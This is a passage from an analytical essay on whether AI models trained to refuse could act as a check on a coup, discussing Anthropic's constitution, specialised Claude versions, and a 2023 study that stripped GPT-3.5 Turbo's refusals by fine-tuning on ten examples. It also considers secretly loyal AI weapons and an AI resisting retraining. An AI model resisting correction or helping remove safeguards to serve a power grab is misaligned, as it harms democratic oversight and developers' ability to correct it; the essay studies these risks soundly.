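Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and states that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In 2025 the company introduced versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. This has an ordinary purpose, since intelligence analysts need a model that will read secret documents, but the published constitution does not specify which rules those versions follow.

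OpenAI says its red lines apply to every deployment. But both companies wrote their own rules and can change them, and the Department of War can turn to a supplier with weaker rules.

Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Companies can screen the retraining customers do through their services, but not what someone does with a copy of the weights. A president could therefore train an open-weight model to obey him.

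The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining by Anthropic. If a thief takes the weights, or someone inside the company bypasses its official procedures, Claude should stop helping but still not resist. Anthropic reasonably worries that a model that resisted retraining to protect democracy might also resist when its developers needed to correct a dangerous mistake. But this rule means Claude will refuse to help with a coup only as long as the people in charge of its training want it to.

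### Verdict

Soldiers and officials who refuse orders are among the best protections against a president who moves quickly and openly, especially if the legislature can meet and vote. They are less reliable in a gradual self-coup, and they protect less as machines replace them. AI trained to refuse could restore some of that protection if the president cannot retrain it or buy a more obedient model. Allies will probably matter only if they learn of the plan early.

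If a company tried to seize power alone, soldiers would have no duty to obey its chief executive, but the executive would not need their obedience if the weapons were secretly loyal. AI systems that do research could make such a loyalty harder to create if they were trained to refuse to help, unless the chief executive controlled their training. If the president and the company worked together, they could train the AI not to refuse, and only the people remaining in the chain of command could still do so.
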